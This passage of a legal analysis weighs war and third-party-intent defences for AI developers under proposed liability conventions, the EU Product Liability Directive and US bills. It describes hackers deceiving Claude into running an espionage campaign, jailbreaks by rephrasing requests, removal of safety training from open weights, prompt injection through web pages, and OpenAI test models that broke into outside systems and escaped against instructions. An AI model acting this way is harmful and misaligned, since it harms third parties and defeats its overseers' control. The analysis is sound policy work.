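The developer often has the best remaining evidence of who carried out an attack, since it can see the attacker's accounts and instructions. Under a convention, it would also be the defendant. If blaming a foreign state could free it from liability, its investigators would have an incentive to do so. A convention could reduce this conflict of interest by letting a court-appointed expert examine the records.

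### Spying and blackouts

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The hackers told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not say how it had identified the group. China's foreign ministry complained of "accusations made without evidence".

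The war clause would not help a developer here, even if the developer could prove that China was responsible, because states constantly steal each other's secrets without being in an armed conflict. The developer would need a third-party intent clause, which does not depend on whether the hackers worked for a government.

Espionage during a war is harder to classify. The 2026 Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude against Ukrainian ministries, military staff and drone suppliers. The operator's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. To reach some targets, the operator broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. A court could reasonably treat the theft of drone designs as an act of the war in Ukraine. It might treat malware on an ordinary guest's phone the same way if the operator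 had spread it to catch Ukrainian officials. But the operator also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body with no obvious connection to the war. The war clause should not cover that theft, even though the same attacker used the same model.

Suppose a government at peace with its neighbour uses a commercial model to shut down the neighbour's power grid in January. International lawyers broadly accept that a cyber-attack between states could start an armed conflict by itself if it destroyed things or killed people as a bombing would, but they disagree about an attack that only switches equipment off. No government has publicly treated a cyber-attack alone as the start of an armed conflict. The developer would almost certainly have no war defence if power returned after six hours with little damage. The defence would become plausible if the attack burned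 out transformers and hundreds of people froze to death, so the developer would be more likely to escape liability because its model had done more harm.

Drafters could prevent this by borrowing the definition of war in the 2023 Lloyd's clause, which requires armed conflict "involving physical force". A purely digital attack would then count as war only if it was part of a wider conflict that involved such force. The treaty should leave out the clause's separate exclusion for attacks that cripple a state, which would bring the problem back.

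If the two countries are already fighting and the attacker shuts down the grid to support an offensive, the war clause very probably applies under any of these definitions. It may also defeat claims by people and companies in countries that are not in the war. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military used the network, but so did German wind farms, whose operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. If the hackers had used an AI model and a convention modelled on the nuclear liability conventions had covered the damage, the model's developer could have pleaded armed conflict as a defence to a German company's claim, even though Germany was not at war.

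The operator must still show that the attack was connected with the war. A ransomware gang that attacks a hospital in Kyiv for money does not commit an act of armed conflict simply because Ukraine is at war.

### Strikes on data centres

Armies attacked data centres repeatedly in 2026. In March drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud business said it could not restart several of them (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

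Data centres became targets in the war in Ukraine that autumn. In October the Ukrainian company Fire Point said its drones had hit the largest data centre of the Russian internet company Yandex and disabled several modules there (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* counts three Yandex sites hit in about a week, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

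Missile strikes in a war between states are the easiest cases for the war clause, because they are acts of armed conflict under any definition and attackers often admit to them. Customers who lost data might still have an argument under the 1997 Vienna wording, which concerns the cause of the damage itself. A strike destroys one building, and data is lost for good only if nobody kept a usable copy elsewhere, so they could argue that the real cause was the missing backup.

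The developer's own response to a strike can also cause damage. For example, it might redirect a hospital's requests to an older model that then recommends a fatal dose. The hospital was using the older model because of the strike, but the dosing error caused the death, so the developer should probably pay under either nuclear wording.

An AI convention may not need to deal with most strikes on data centres. A damaged data centre usually just stops working, unlike a damaged reactor, which can poison people far away. Customers lose data and business, and their contracts normally settle who bears that loss. The convention would matter mainly where a model controls something dangerous, such as a chemical plant, that becomes unsafe when the model stops.

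### Military AI outside the treaty

When an army's own AI system causes damage, the war clause may not arise, because the liability convention may not apply to military systems. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI and a likely model for later ones. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set up a liability scheme. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence. It also lets each state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law.

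The nuclear treaties mostly cover only peaceful uses. The 1997 protocol added an article to the Vienna Convention that excludes installations used for non-peaceful purposes, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation covers operators of installations used for peaceful purposes. The Paris Convention is less clear because, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, it has no specific rule on military installations and only mentions the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in its preamble.

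Governments have strong political reasons for these exclusions. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships covered warships, which was a main reason the United States and the Soviet Union stayed out. It never came into force. The oil pollution convention avoided this difficulty by exempting warships.

A military exclusion leaves out much more than a war clause does. Suppose an army tests an AI-controlled drone during a peacetime exercise, and the drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a target and kills the driver. The war clause would not apply because there is no armed conflict, and neither would a defence for deliberate misuse, because no outsider meant to cause damage. The army would have to pay under a convention that covered military systems, but the driver's family would have no claim under one with the Council of Europe's defence exclusion.

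A victim's family could sue under ordinary law, but the army has protections there too. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but not for combat activities in wartime or for many policy decisions. Since 1988, military suppliers have also had a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. An AI developer might find this defence hard to use, because nobody can specify a large model's behaviour very precisely.

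If the developer did have to pay, its insurance might not cover the payment. The *Merck* court discussed an earlier New Jersey case about Diamond Shamrock, which made the herbicide Agent Orange for American forces in Vietnam. The company helped pay for a settlement with veterans and tried to recover its share from its liability insurers. The court in that case let the insurers rely on their war exclusion because the herbicide's only foreseeable use was in that war. This reasoning would apply to a company that sells software for choosing bombing targets, but not to one whose general-purpose model an army happens to use.

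A military exclusion is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A nuclear installation usually has one main purpose, whereas the same model can summarise medical notes for a hospital and analyse drone footage for an army. An exclusion for any model with a military customer could remove most leading developers from the convention. Drafters should therefore exclude particular uses rather than whole models. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a billing system in a military hospital that also treats civilians.

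The largest gap may come from leaked military cyber tools. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a way of breaking into Windows computers, but lost control of it. After it was published in April 2017, attackers used it in the WannaCry malware, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service, and then in NotPetya. If an agency lost control of an AI hacking system in the same way, a national security exclusion would stop foreign hospitals from claiming against the agency under the convention, and state immunity would usually stop them from suing it in their own courts.

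### War torts

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a category of "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state must compensate the victims. War crimes law punishes individuals who act intentionally or recklessly. If an autonomous weapon attacks civilians although nobody intended it, there may be no one to prosecute, but the state that deployed it could still be required to compensate the victims. Crootof argued that this would deter states from using methods that lead to violations and give injured people a remedy that criminal trials do not provide.

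*War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, proposes a stricter rule for lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The state would be liable without proof of fault, as it might be for blasting or another abnormally dangerous activity. The article argues that a negligence rule would achieve little because no amount of care removes the risk once nobody can redirect the weapon. It would keep negligence for non-lethal and semi-autonomous weapons, with claims brought against the manufacturer.

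A rule that imposes strict liability for autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones would be easy to exploit. An army could have a soldier approve each target after a two-second glance, call the weapon semi-autonomous and avoid strict liability. The rule could also push armies towards weapons that kill more bystanders. A state would have to pay if its autonomous drone killed two bystanders, but would owe nothing if it used artillery instead and killed twenty.

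Crootof's original proposal has a different weakness, because it requires a violation of humanitarian law. That law permits attacks expected to kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage, and an honest mistake may not violate it either. In 2022 Crootof extended the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians. This would cover these cases and remove the incentive to prefer artillery, but it would cost states far more.

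Courts have been reluctant to make states pay for military operations. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Four years later Germany's highest civil court rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan that killed dozens of civilians and had been ordered by a German colonel. The court held that German state liability law did not cover combat operations abroad, partly because such claims could limit Germany's freedom to act with its allies. A war torts treaty would have to override both state immunity and national limits on liability like Germany's, and the states with the most military AI would have the least reason to sign it.

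Another objection is moral: a rich state could treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. This is more convincing against a scheme that replaced criminal trials than against Crootof's, which keeps them. States already sometimes make voluntary payments. The Pentagon offered money to relatives of the ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in August 2021, but the families had no right to it.

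States have accepted liability before for accidents with military equipment, in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. It covered Cosmos 954, the Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada. A protocol on military AI could follow that precedent and make the state that deploys a system liable, at least for peacetime accidents. States would probably accept this much more readily than liability for everything their armies do in a war.

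## Misuse by users, stolen models and AI systems that act on their own

Few of the people who misuse AI models belong to an army, so the war clause would seldom protect a developer from claims over their crimes. The developer would need a third-party intent clause instead. The oil treaties' version applies only if an outsider "wholly caused" the damage on purpose. That test is awkward to apply to AI, because the person who misuses a model is often a paying customer and the model contributes to the damage.

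### Whether misuse is an "incident"

The existing treaties suit sabotage better than misuse of an AI model. A saboteur releases a hazard that the operator keeps on its own site, while someone who misuses a model does harm elsewhere with a product that the developer supplied. The oil convention covers contamination from oil that escapes from the ship, and the Paris Convention covers incidents at a nuclear installation or involving material from one.

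An AI convention built the same way might define an incident as a failure at the developer's facilities or the escape of a model from its control. An agent's escape from a test environment would qualify, and the theft of model weights probably would too. A customer's use of a chatbot to help with a poisoning would not, because the developer meant its customers to have access. The Paris Convention similarly excludes finished medical radioisotopes.

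The developer would then need no defence under the convention. Victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law, but they would usually have to prove fault, and the convention's compulsory insurance would not cover their claim.

Drafters could instead define an incident by its results, as Trout's proposal for "Critical AI Occurrences" does. The ARCH Act, the model bill for US states that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, also does this. The Act covers catastrophic harm from a frontier model whether the incident starts in the developer's data centre or on a customer's laptop. A third-party intent clause matters mainly under this kind of definition.

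### "Wholly caused" when the model helped

Suppose a man with a grudge against a city uses a company's model to plan how to poison the city's water supply, and 200 people die.

The developer would argue that the attacker alone chose to kill. He lied about his purpose, broke the company's terms of use and did the physical work himself, while thousands of students used the same model for chemistry homework. The victims would reply that he had wanted to poison the city for years and could not work out how until the model explained it. They would argue that he did not "wholly" cause the deaths, because the model supplied the capability.

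In this simple form, the victims' argument would also deny the defence to every shipowner, because the oil on a ship is a necessary part of every spill. "Wholly" has to mean that no fault or defect on the operator's side contributed. The model's usefulness to the poisoner should therefore not defeat the defence by itself.

The victims have a better argument when the model works as an agent. Oil does not help a saboteur open the valve, but a model can find the weak point in a water company's network, write the attack code and run it. The developer's own system has then carried out much of the attack. A court could reasonably decide that, for this reason alone, the user did not wholly cause the damage, even if the safeguards were good.

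In most other cases, the defence would depend on the quality of the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If the poisoner used a trick like this that had circulated online for months, the defence should fail, because the safeguard resembles the unlocked tap in the *Empress Car* case. If he spent a year finding a method that would have defeated every developer's safeguards, the developer would have a fair claim to the defence.

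Victims might argue that someone will eventually break any safeguard, so any model with dangerous knowledge is defective from the day it goes on sale. If courts accepted this, the defence would no longer apply to most capable models. Drafters who want that result should leave the clause out rather than rely on judges to make it ineffective.

A developer also has chances to intervene that a tank owner lacks. The poisoner may use the model for weeks, and the developer can monitor his account. If its systems flagged him and nobody acted, the inaction contributed to the deaths, however ingenious his method was. A version of this argument is before the American courts. One lawsuit over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 accuses OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter to the authorities after her ChatGPT account was flagged for "gun violence activity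 and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026).

A developer that offered the model with no safeguards should almost always lose the defence. It might plead that its tests had not revealed the dangerous capability. That plea could help under the Lugano wording, where the defence depends on whether safety measures were appropriate, but the oil clause concerns what caused the damage, not what the owner knew.

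The developer's hardest argument to answer is that the poisoner would have got the same help from a rival's model. It would compare its missing safeguards to an alarm that was off but would not have stopped the spill anyway. But the alarm played no part in causing the spill, whereas the model gave the poisoner his instructions. Courts do not normally excuse a supplier because a competitor would have made the same sale. If they accepted the argument here, every developer could make it about its rivals, and the victims would recover from none of them.

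Other companies' mistakes can also defeat the defence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that one company may supply the AI model for a biology project while another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. If a terrorist orders DNA from a supplier that skips its customer checks, the supplier is careless but does not intend damage. Read literally, the oil clause then does not protect the developer, because the terrorist's intentional act did not cause the *whole* of the damage. Under a convention that channels all claims to the developer, the developer would pay for the supplier's mistake as well as its own.

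### Open and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is watching. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200.

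If the poisoner used a stripped model of this kind, the developer would argue that it had released a safe product and that others had made it dangerous. But when it is well known that the safeguards can be removed for $200, publishing the weights is much like leaving the tap without a lock. The defence is also weaker if a hobbyist posted the "uncensored" version online. Hobbyists usually want a model that answers every question and intend no damage, so the developer cannot show that deliberate wrongdoing was the whole cause.

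The developer has a stronger case if the alteration added the danger. For example, if the original model could provide no useful information about toxins and a group trained it on secret data from the group's own laboratory, the developer contributed little more than the maker of the group's computers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the ARCH Act, tries to make this distinction. It does not treat a developer as the manufacturer if somebody else substantially altered the model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm (the legally relevant cause, not a remote one). The developer must prove both points. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. Stripping the refusals from published weights would not excuse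 the developer under this test, but the secret toxin data might.

**Stolen weights** require separate judgements about the intent of the thief and of whoever later uses the model. Someone who steals a model to sell it does not necessarily intend any damage, so the theft alone should not meet the oil clause's intent requirement. A buyer who uses the model to poison a city does meet it. Whether the buyer "wholly" caused the deaths depends on the developer's security. The defence should fail if an employee could copy the weights to a memory stick because nobody had restricted access. It would probably succeed if a foreign intelligence service spent years on a break-in that no company could have stopped. The clause would therefore tend to excuse the developer when the most capable thieves have the model.

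Nuclear operators remain liable for stolen fuel however good their security was, and an AI convention could apply the same rule to developers whose models are stolen. The theft would be harder to prove than with fuel, because a thief copies the model's weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. If the thief then trains the copy for months, even an expert may struggle to show whose model it was.

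A time limit on claims would be easier to justify for stolen model weights than for stolen nuclear fuel. Plutonium will be just as dangerous 30 years after it is stolen, but within a few years of a model's theft, anyone will probably be able to use far stronger models for free.

### American law on other people's crimes

In the United States, a crime by someone else frees a defendant from liability if it is a superseding cause, an intervening event that the law treats as the real cause of the harm. In negligence cases, a crime is not a superseding cause if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby door broken despite repeated burglaries cannot avoid liability by blaming the next burglar.

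The rule is less settled for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, where liability is strict. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the defendant is liable even if a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct caused the harm. The Restatement does not list deliberate conduct, so it leaves open whether the defendant is liable for harm a third person causes deliberately. The third-party intent clause settles that question.

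Courts disagree sharply about liability for stolen explosives. In December 1973 thieves blew up an explosives store north of Anchorage to hide an earlier theft. Intruders had broken into the store at least six times before, according to LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co.* The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store absolutely liable because the thieves' crime was not "highly extraordinary".

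The Indiana Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc* (1981). Dynamite stolen from the company exploded at the plaintiff's house nearly three weeks after the theft and more than 100 miles away. The company had reported the loss within 24 hours of discovering it. The court treated the theft as a superseding cause, as Casebriefs explains, and declined to call the storage of dynamite ultrahazardous in every case. The judges remarked that courts had handled such cases in "widely divergent manners". *Washington State University v. Industrial Rock Products, Inc* (Andersen, 1984) concerned a similar dispute, over an explosion that did about $200,000 of damage to a student dormitory. The trial judge dismissed the university's strict liability claim against the quarry from which the explosives had allegedly been stolen.

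The Alaskan thieves blew up the store itself, while in the other two cases the explosives went off elsewhere. If judges made the same distinction for AI, a developer would be strictly liable when criminals wreck its data centre but not when they use its stolen model against a hospital abroad. Distance is a poor test for software because a thief can send a copy across the world in minutes. Foreseeability is a better test, and it favours victims because leading developers publicly list the theft of model weights among the risks they plan for.

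Developers would also cite the fertiliser cases. In 1998 and 1999 federal appeals courts rejected claims against manufacturers whose products bombers had allegedly made into explosives for the attacks on Oklahoma City in 1995 and the World Trade Center in 1993. The comparison works when a user takes ordinary chemistry answers and uses them to make a weapon. It works less well when a model helps with every step, because a model, unlike fertiliser, can refuse requests.

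The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may be the first real test. In September, students and others who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government also sued that month. The Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn about a dangerous user, or whether its silence caused the harm. Even without a treaty, a ruling that the shooter's crime was a superseding cause would give American developers much of the protection that a third-party intent clause offers.

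Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Those harms include the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill's protection is wider than that of the oil clause, because a developer that was careless but not reckless would keep it even if its carelessness contributed to the attack. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

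### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union treats software as a product and has rejected a general defence based on third parties' acts. Under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because someone else's act also caused the damage, and the article makes no exception for crimes. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

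The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which has a similar rule on third parties but does not mention software. If an update substantially modifies an older model, the new rules apply from the date of the update.

Victims benefit from Article 13 only if the product is defective, which means less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive and the oil clause therefore apply much the same test, which is whether something was wrong on the defendant's side. But a shipowner has to prove that nothing was wrong, whereas under the directive the victim has to prove the defect. Courts can make this easier by ordering the developer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

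It is uncertain whether a model that helps a poisoner is defective in this sense. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are children and machine operators who lose concentration, which are very different from mass murder. The developer would compare its model to a kitchen knife, which does not become defective when someone uses it to stab a neighbour. The victims would reply that the public expects a model to refuse such requests, since developers advertise safeguards against them. A company that sells a separate filter to block dangerous requests is more exposed to liability, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

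The directive offers little help to people harmed by a model whose weights were stolen. A manufacturer is exempt from liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held that the older version of this exemption mainly covers products that someone other than the producer took out of the manufacturing process. An unreleased model copied by a thief fits that description well.

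Whether the directive covers an open-weight model depends on why the developer released it. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a university group's model. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers is probably covered, because the directive includes products supplied free of charge in the course of business.

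Anyone who substantially modifies a product and markets it takes on the manufacturer's liability, but a criminal who alters a model for private use does not. The original developer could argue that the defect probably arose after release. The victims would have to reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

The directive does not apply to nuclear damage that the nuclear conventions cover. If the EU made a similar exception for damage covered by an AI convention with an oil-style defence, European victims of a deliberate attack could lose the directive's protection and be worse off than they are now.

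### The ARCH Act

The ARCH Act contains no defence for war, terrorism or misuse. It declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable if a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

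Deaths and injuries count towards the liability threshold whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer could therefore be liable if a hundred users each killed one person with a model's help in that period, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone falls far below the threshold.

The bill still makes the developer liable only for harm "caused by" its model, and contributors are not liable if no reasonable jury could find that they were a proximate cause. The text does not state whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. Because the bill describes frontier development as abnormally dangerous under the state's common law, judges would probably turn to the cases on stolen explosives. If they did, the poisoned city's residents would have a good chance of winning in Alaska but a worse one in Indiana.

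The victims' best argument would be the bill's purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of the harm the bill targets. People who build bioweapons are nearly always criminals or governments, so a court that held that every crime breaks the chain of causation would exclude the summary's own example. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that a third party's deliberate act is not a superseding cause would settle the point. An AI convention that left out the third-party intent clause would need the same sentence, or developers could bring the defence back as an argument about causation.

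For open weights, the bill makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the released model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The time limit reflects how quickly models age, but the victims of an attacker who waits until the sixth year may have no claim. They could argue that the general rule, which has no such limit, still applies. The developer would answer that the specific rule displaces it.

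The bill has no rule for stolen weights. A theft is not a release, so the general rule would apply without the five-year limit. A company that published its weights in 2027 might therefore be safe from claims in 2033, while a company that tried to protect its weights but had them stolen in 2027 could still face claims, a difference the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

The bill also extends liability back along what it calls the chain of development. This includes the developer of a base model that somebody else distilled, which means training a new model on the base model's outputs. The text does not require the first developer to have consented, so a company might share liability for a copy that a rival made against its wishes. The bill exempts users and businesses that deploy a model if they are independent of the developer, but victims can still sue them under other laws.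 That is fairer than the nuclear conventions' rule, which can protect even a saboteur from victims' claims.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 instead requires a plaintiff to prove that an AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it (Weil 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). Weil, a law professor who helped design the bill, wanted to close the gap where an AI system does wrong and nobody is liable. For deliberate misuse, the bill works like a third-party intent clause without the word "wholly", and the victim carries the burden of proof. Other law would decide whether the poisoner's victims could sue the developer.

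| What happened | EU directive | ARCH Act | Rhode Island bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user defeats the safeguards and kills 200 people | Developer pays if the model was defective | Developer pays unless the crime breaks causation | No claim against the developer |
| A user kills 200 people with altered open weights | Depends on why the developer released them and whether they were already defective | Developer pays for foreseeable harm within five years | No claim against the developer |
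| A thief copies an unreleased model and a buyer kills 200 people | Developer probably exempt | General rule, with no special time limit | No claim against the developer |
| An agent causes 200 deaths that nobody intended or foresaw | Developer pays if the model was defective | Developer pays | Developer pays if a human would be liable |

### Agents that act without instructions

AI systems sometimes do harm without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face. Altman called the breach "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That same week the company reported a separate escape by the same unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that there had been at least four breaches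 by late July, and that OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. The data taken was fairly harmless. In September the AI researcher Bengio told governments that agents had acted "against instructions" in ways that would be crimes for a human (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

A developer facing a claim over such an incident should not escape liability by arguing that the agent was the third party. The oil convention's definition of a person covers individuals, partnerships and public or private bodies, and no country recognises an AI system as any of these. The agent is also the developer's own system, so it is even less of an outsider than a deckhand who opens a valve out of spite. A treaty that accepted the argument would excuse developers for the hazard that makes AI different from other software.

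The ARCH Act expressly rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or appeared to have intelligence or intent. The preamble to the EU directive similarly states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

An express bar matters because courts may soon have to attribute mental states to AI systems for other reasons. The Rhode Island bill lets a court presume that an AI system had the mental state the court would infer from the same conduct by a human, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. This helps victims of an agent that sends fraudulent emails, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. But in a convention with a third-party intent clause, the presumption would give the developer half of a defence by attributing intent to the agent. Drafters who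 adopt the presumption should also adopt the ARCH Act's bar.

The July breaches involved no outsider, since OpenAI was running the tests itself. A customer's agent is a harder case. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and covers its tracks. The user is a third party but intended no damage, so the oil clause would not excuse the developer. It probably would not excuse the developer even if the user had written "I don't care how you do it", because recklessness is not intent. As agents make more decisions on their own, developers will be able to blame a human less often.

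This gives developers a reason to search their records, which they control, for any sign that the user wanted the harm. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill requires developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court may draw conclusions against a developer that cannot produce them. A convention with a third-party intent clause would need a similar rule.

An outsider can also hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An outsider whose instructions make a hospital's agent delete patient records clearly meant to cause damage. But developers have known about this weakness for years, and it closely resembles the vulnerability in the EU preamble's example, so the outsider would rarely be the whole cause.

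In other cases the agent goes further than the criminal asked. Suppose a thief tells an agent to copy one company's customer list, and the agent spreads through a shared network and shuts down a hospital, where patients die as a result. The thief committed a crime but did not choose the hospital, and the agent's own conduct caused much of the harm. The developer should pay for the deaths, even if it has a defence against a claim by the company whose list was copied.

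Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, argues that American courts could impose strict liability for advanced AI without new legislation by treating it as an ultrahazardous activity. But courts have traditionally applied that category to physical harm, so it might not cover an agent that only steals data. The ARCH Act would not have covered the July breaches either, because their effects fell far short of its thresholds.

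### How much of the risk comes from misuse

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of catastrophic AI risk that comes from deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks as separate categories but does not calculate how much each contributes.

The evidence of misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the report, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence is about capability rather than actual attacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds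 attackers back.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4 per cent if developers also protected their models well and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are opinions about a rare event, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if they are even roughly right, companies could prevent most of the added risk by taking precautions. A defence that excused developers regardless of their precautions would weaken their incentive to take them.

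The evidence on autonomous systems is changing faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the OpenAI breaches. Those breaches did not meet its definition, but they showed that agents could attack outside companies without instructions. In July 2026 Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

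Even if most of the risk came from misuse, an oil-style clause would excuse developers for only part of that misuse, because many attackers will exploit weak safeguards, careless releases or poor security. If the clause still required intent but dropped the word "wholly", it would excuse developers for nearly all misuse.

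## Why the defences exist and whether the reasons hold for AI

There are four arguments for excusing AI developers from liability for harm caused by war or misuse: war is the state's responsibility, nobody should pay for another person's crime, liability serves no purpose when a company cannot prevent the attack, and insurers will not cover such losses. These arguments developed around nuclear reactors and oil tankers, which are usually the target in an attack. An AI model can also be the attacker's tool, and some of the reasoning does not hold in that case.

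### War as the state's responsibility

The official commentary on the Paris Convention gives only one reason for the war clause. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, all the events in the clause are "the responsibility of the State as a whole". The commentary does not spell out the reasoning, but it presumably runs like this:

1. Only governments can start, prevent or end a war, and only an army can stop another army.
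2. War losses fall on people by chance, so the whole country should share them.
3. The operator should therefore not have to pay for them.

A nuclear operator cannot shoot down missiles, which is a reason not to hold it liable for war damage. But if the whole country should share the losses, the treaty ought to make the state pay, and the Paris Convention only releases the operator. Radiation also crosses borders, and a farmer in a neutral country has no obvious claim on another nation's war relief.

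State responsibility for security does not normally excuse an operator either. A special armed police force has guarded Britain's nuclear sites since 1955, with powers that extend three miles around each one, according to *UK Nuclear Terrorism Insurance Arrangements* (Tetley, 2004). If terrorists got past those officers, the operator would still have to compensate the victims.

For AI, the argument works when a missile hits a data centre, because the developer is then in the same position as the power company. It is much weaker when the attacker uses the developer's model. Suppose a military intelligence unit opens forty accounts under false names and uses the model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. The neighbouring country's army can do nothing about accounts on a foreign company's servers. The developer could have checked who its customers were or noticed what they were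 doing, so governments were not the only ones who could have prevented the harm.

A company that hosts its own model can see how it is used and stop that use, whereas a lorry maker cannot see where its lorry goes or stop it on the road. This difference weakens one argument a developer might make, that armies also use commercial lorries and phones and nobody makes the manufacturers pay. The developer has a better argument that an intelligence service with enough time will get past any check. That may be true of some attacks, but it supports a defence only for attacks that good safeguards would not have stopped.

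The argument that the state should bear responsibility is strong again when the developer's own government uses the model in a war, because the government chose that use and can agree in the contract to cover the developer's losses.

### Paying for somebody else's crime

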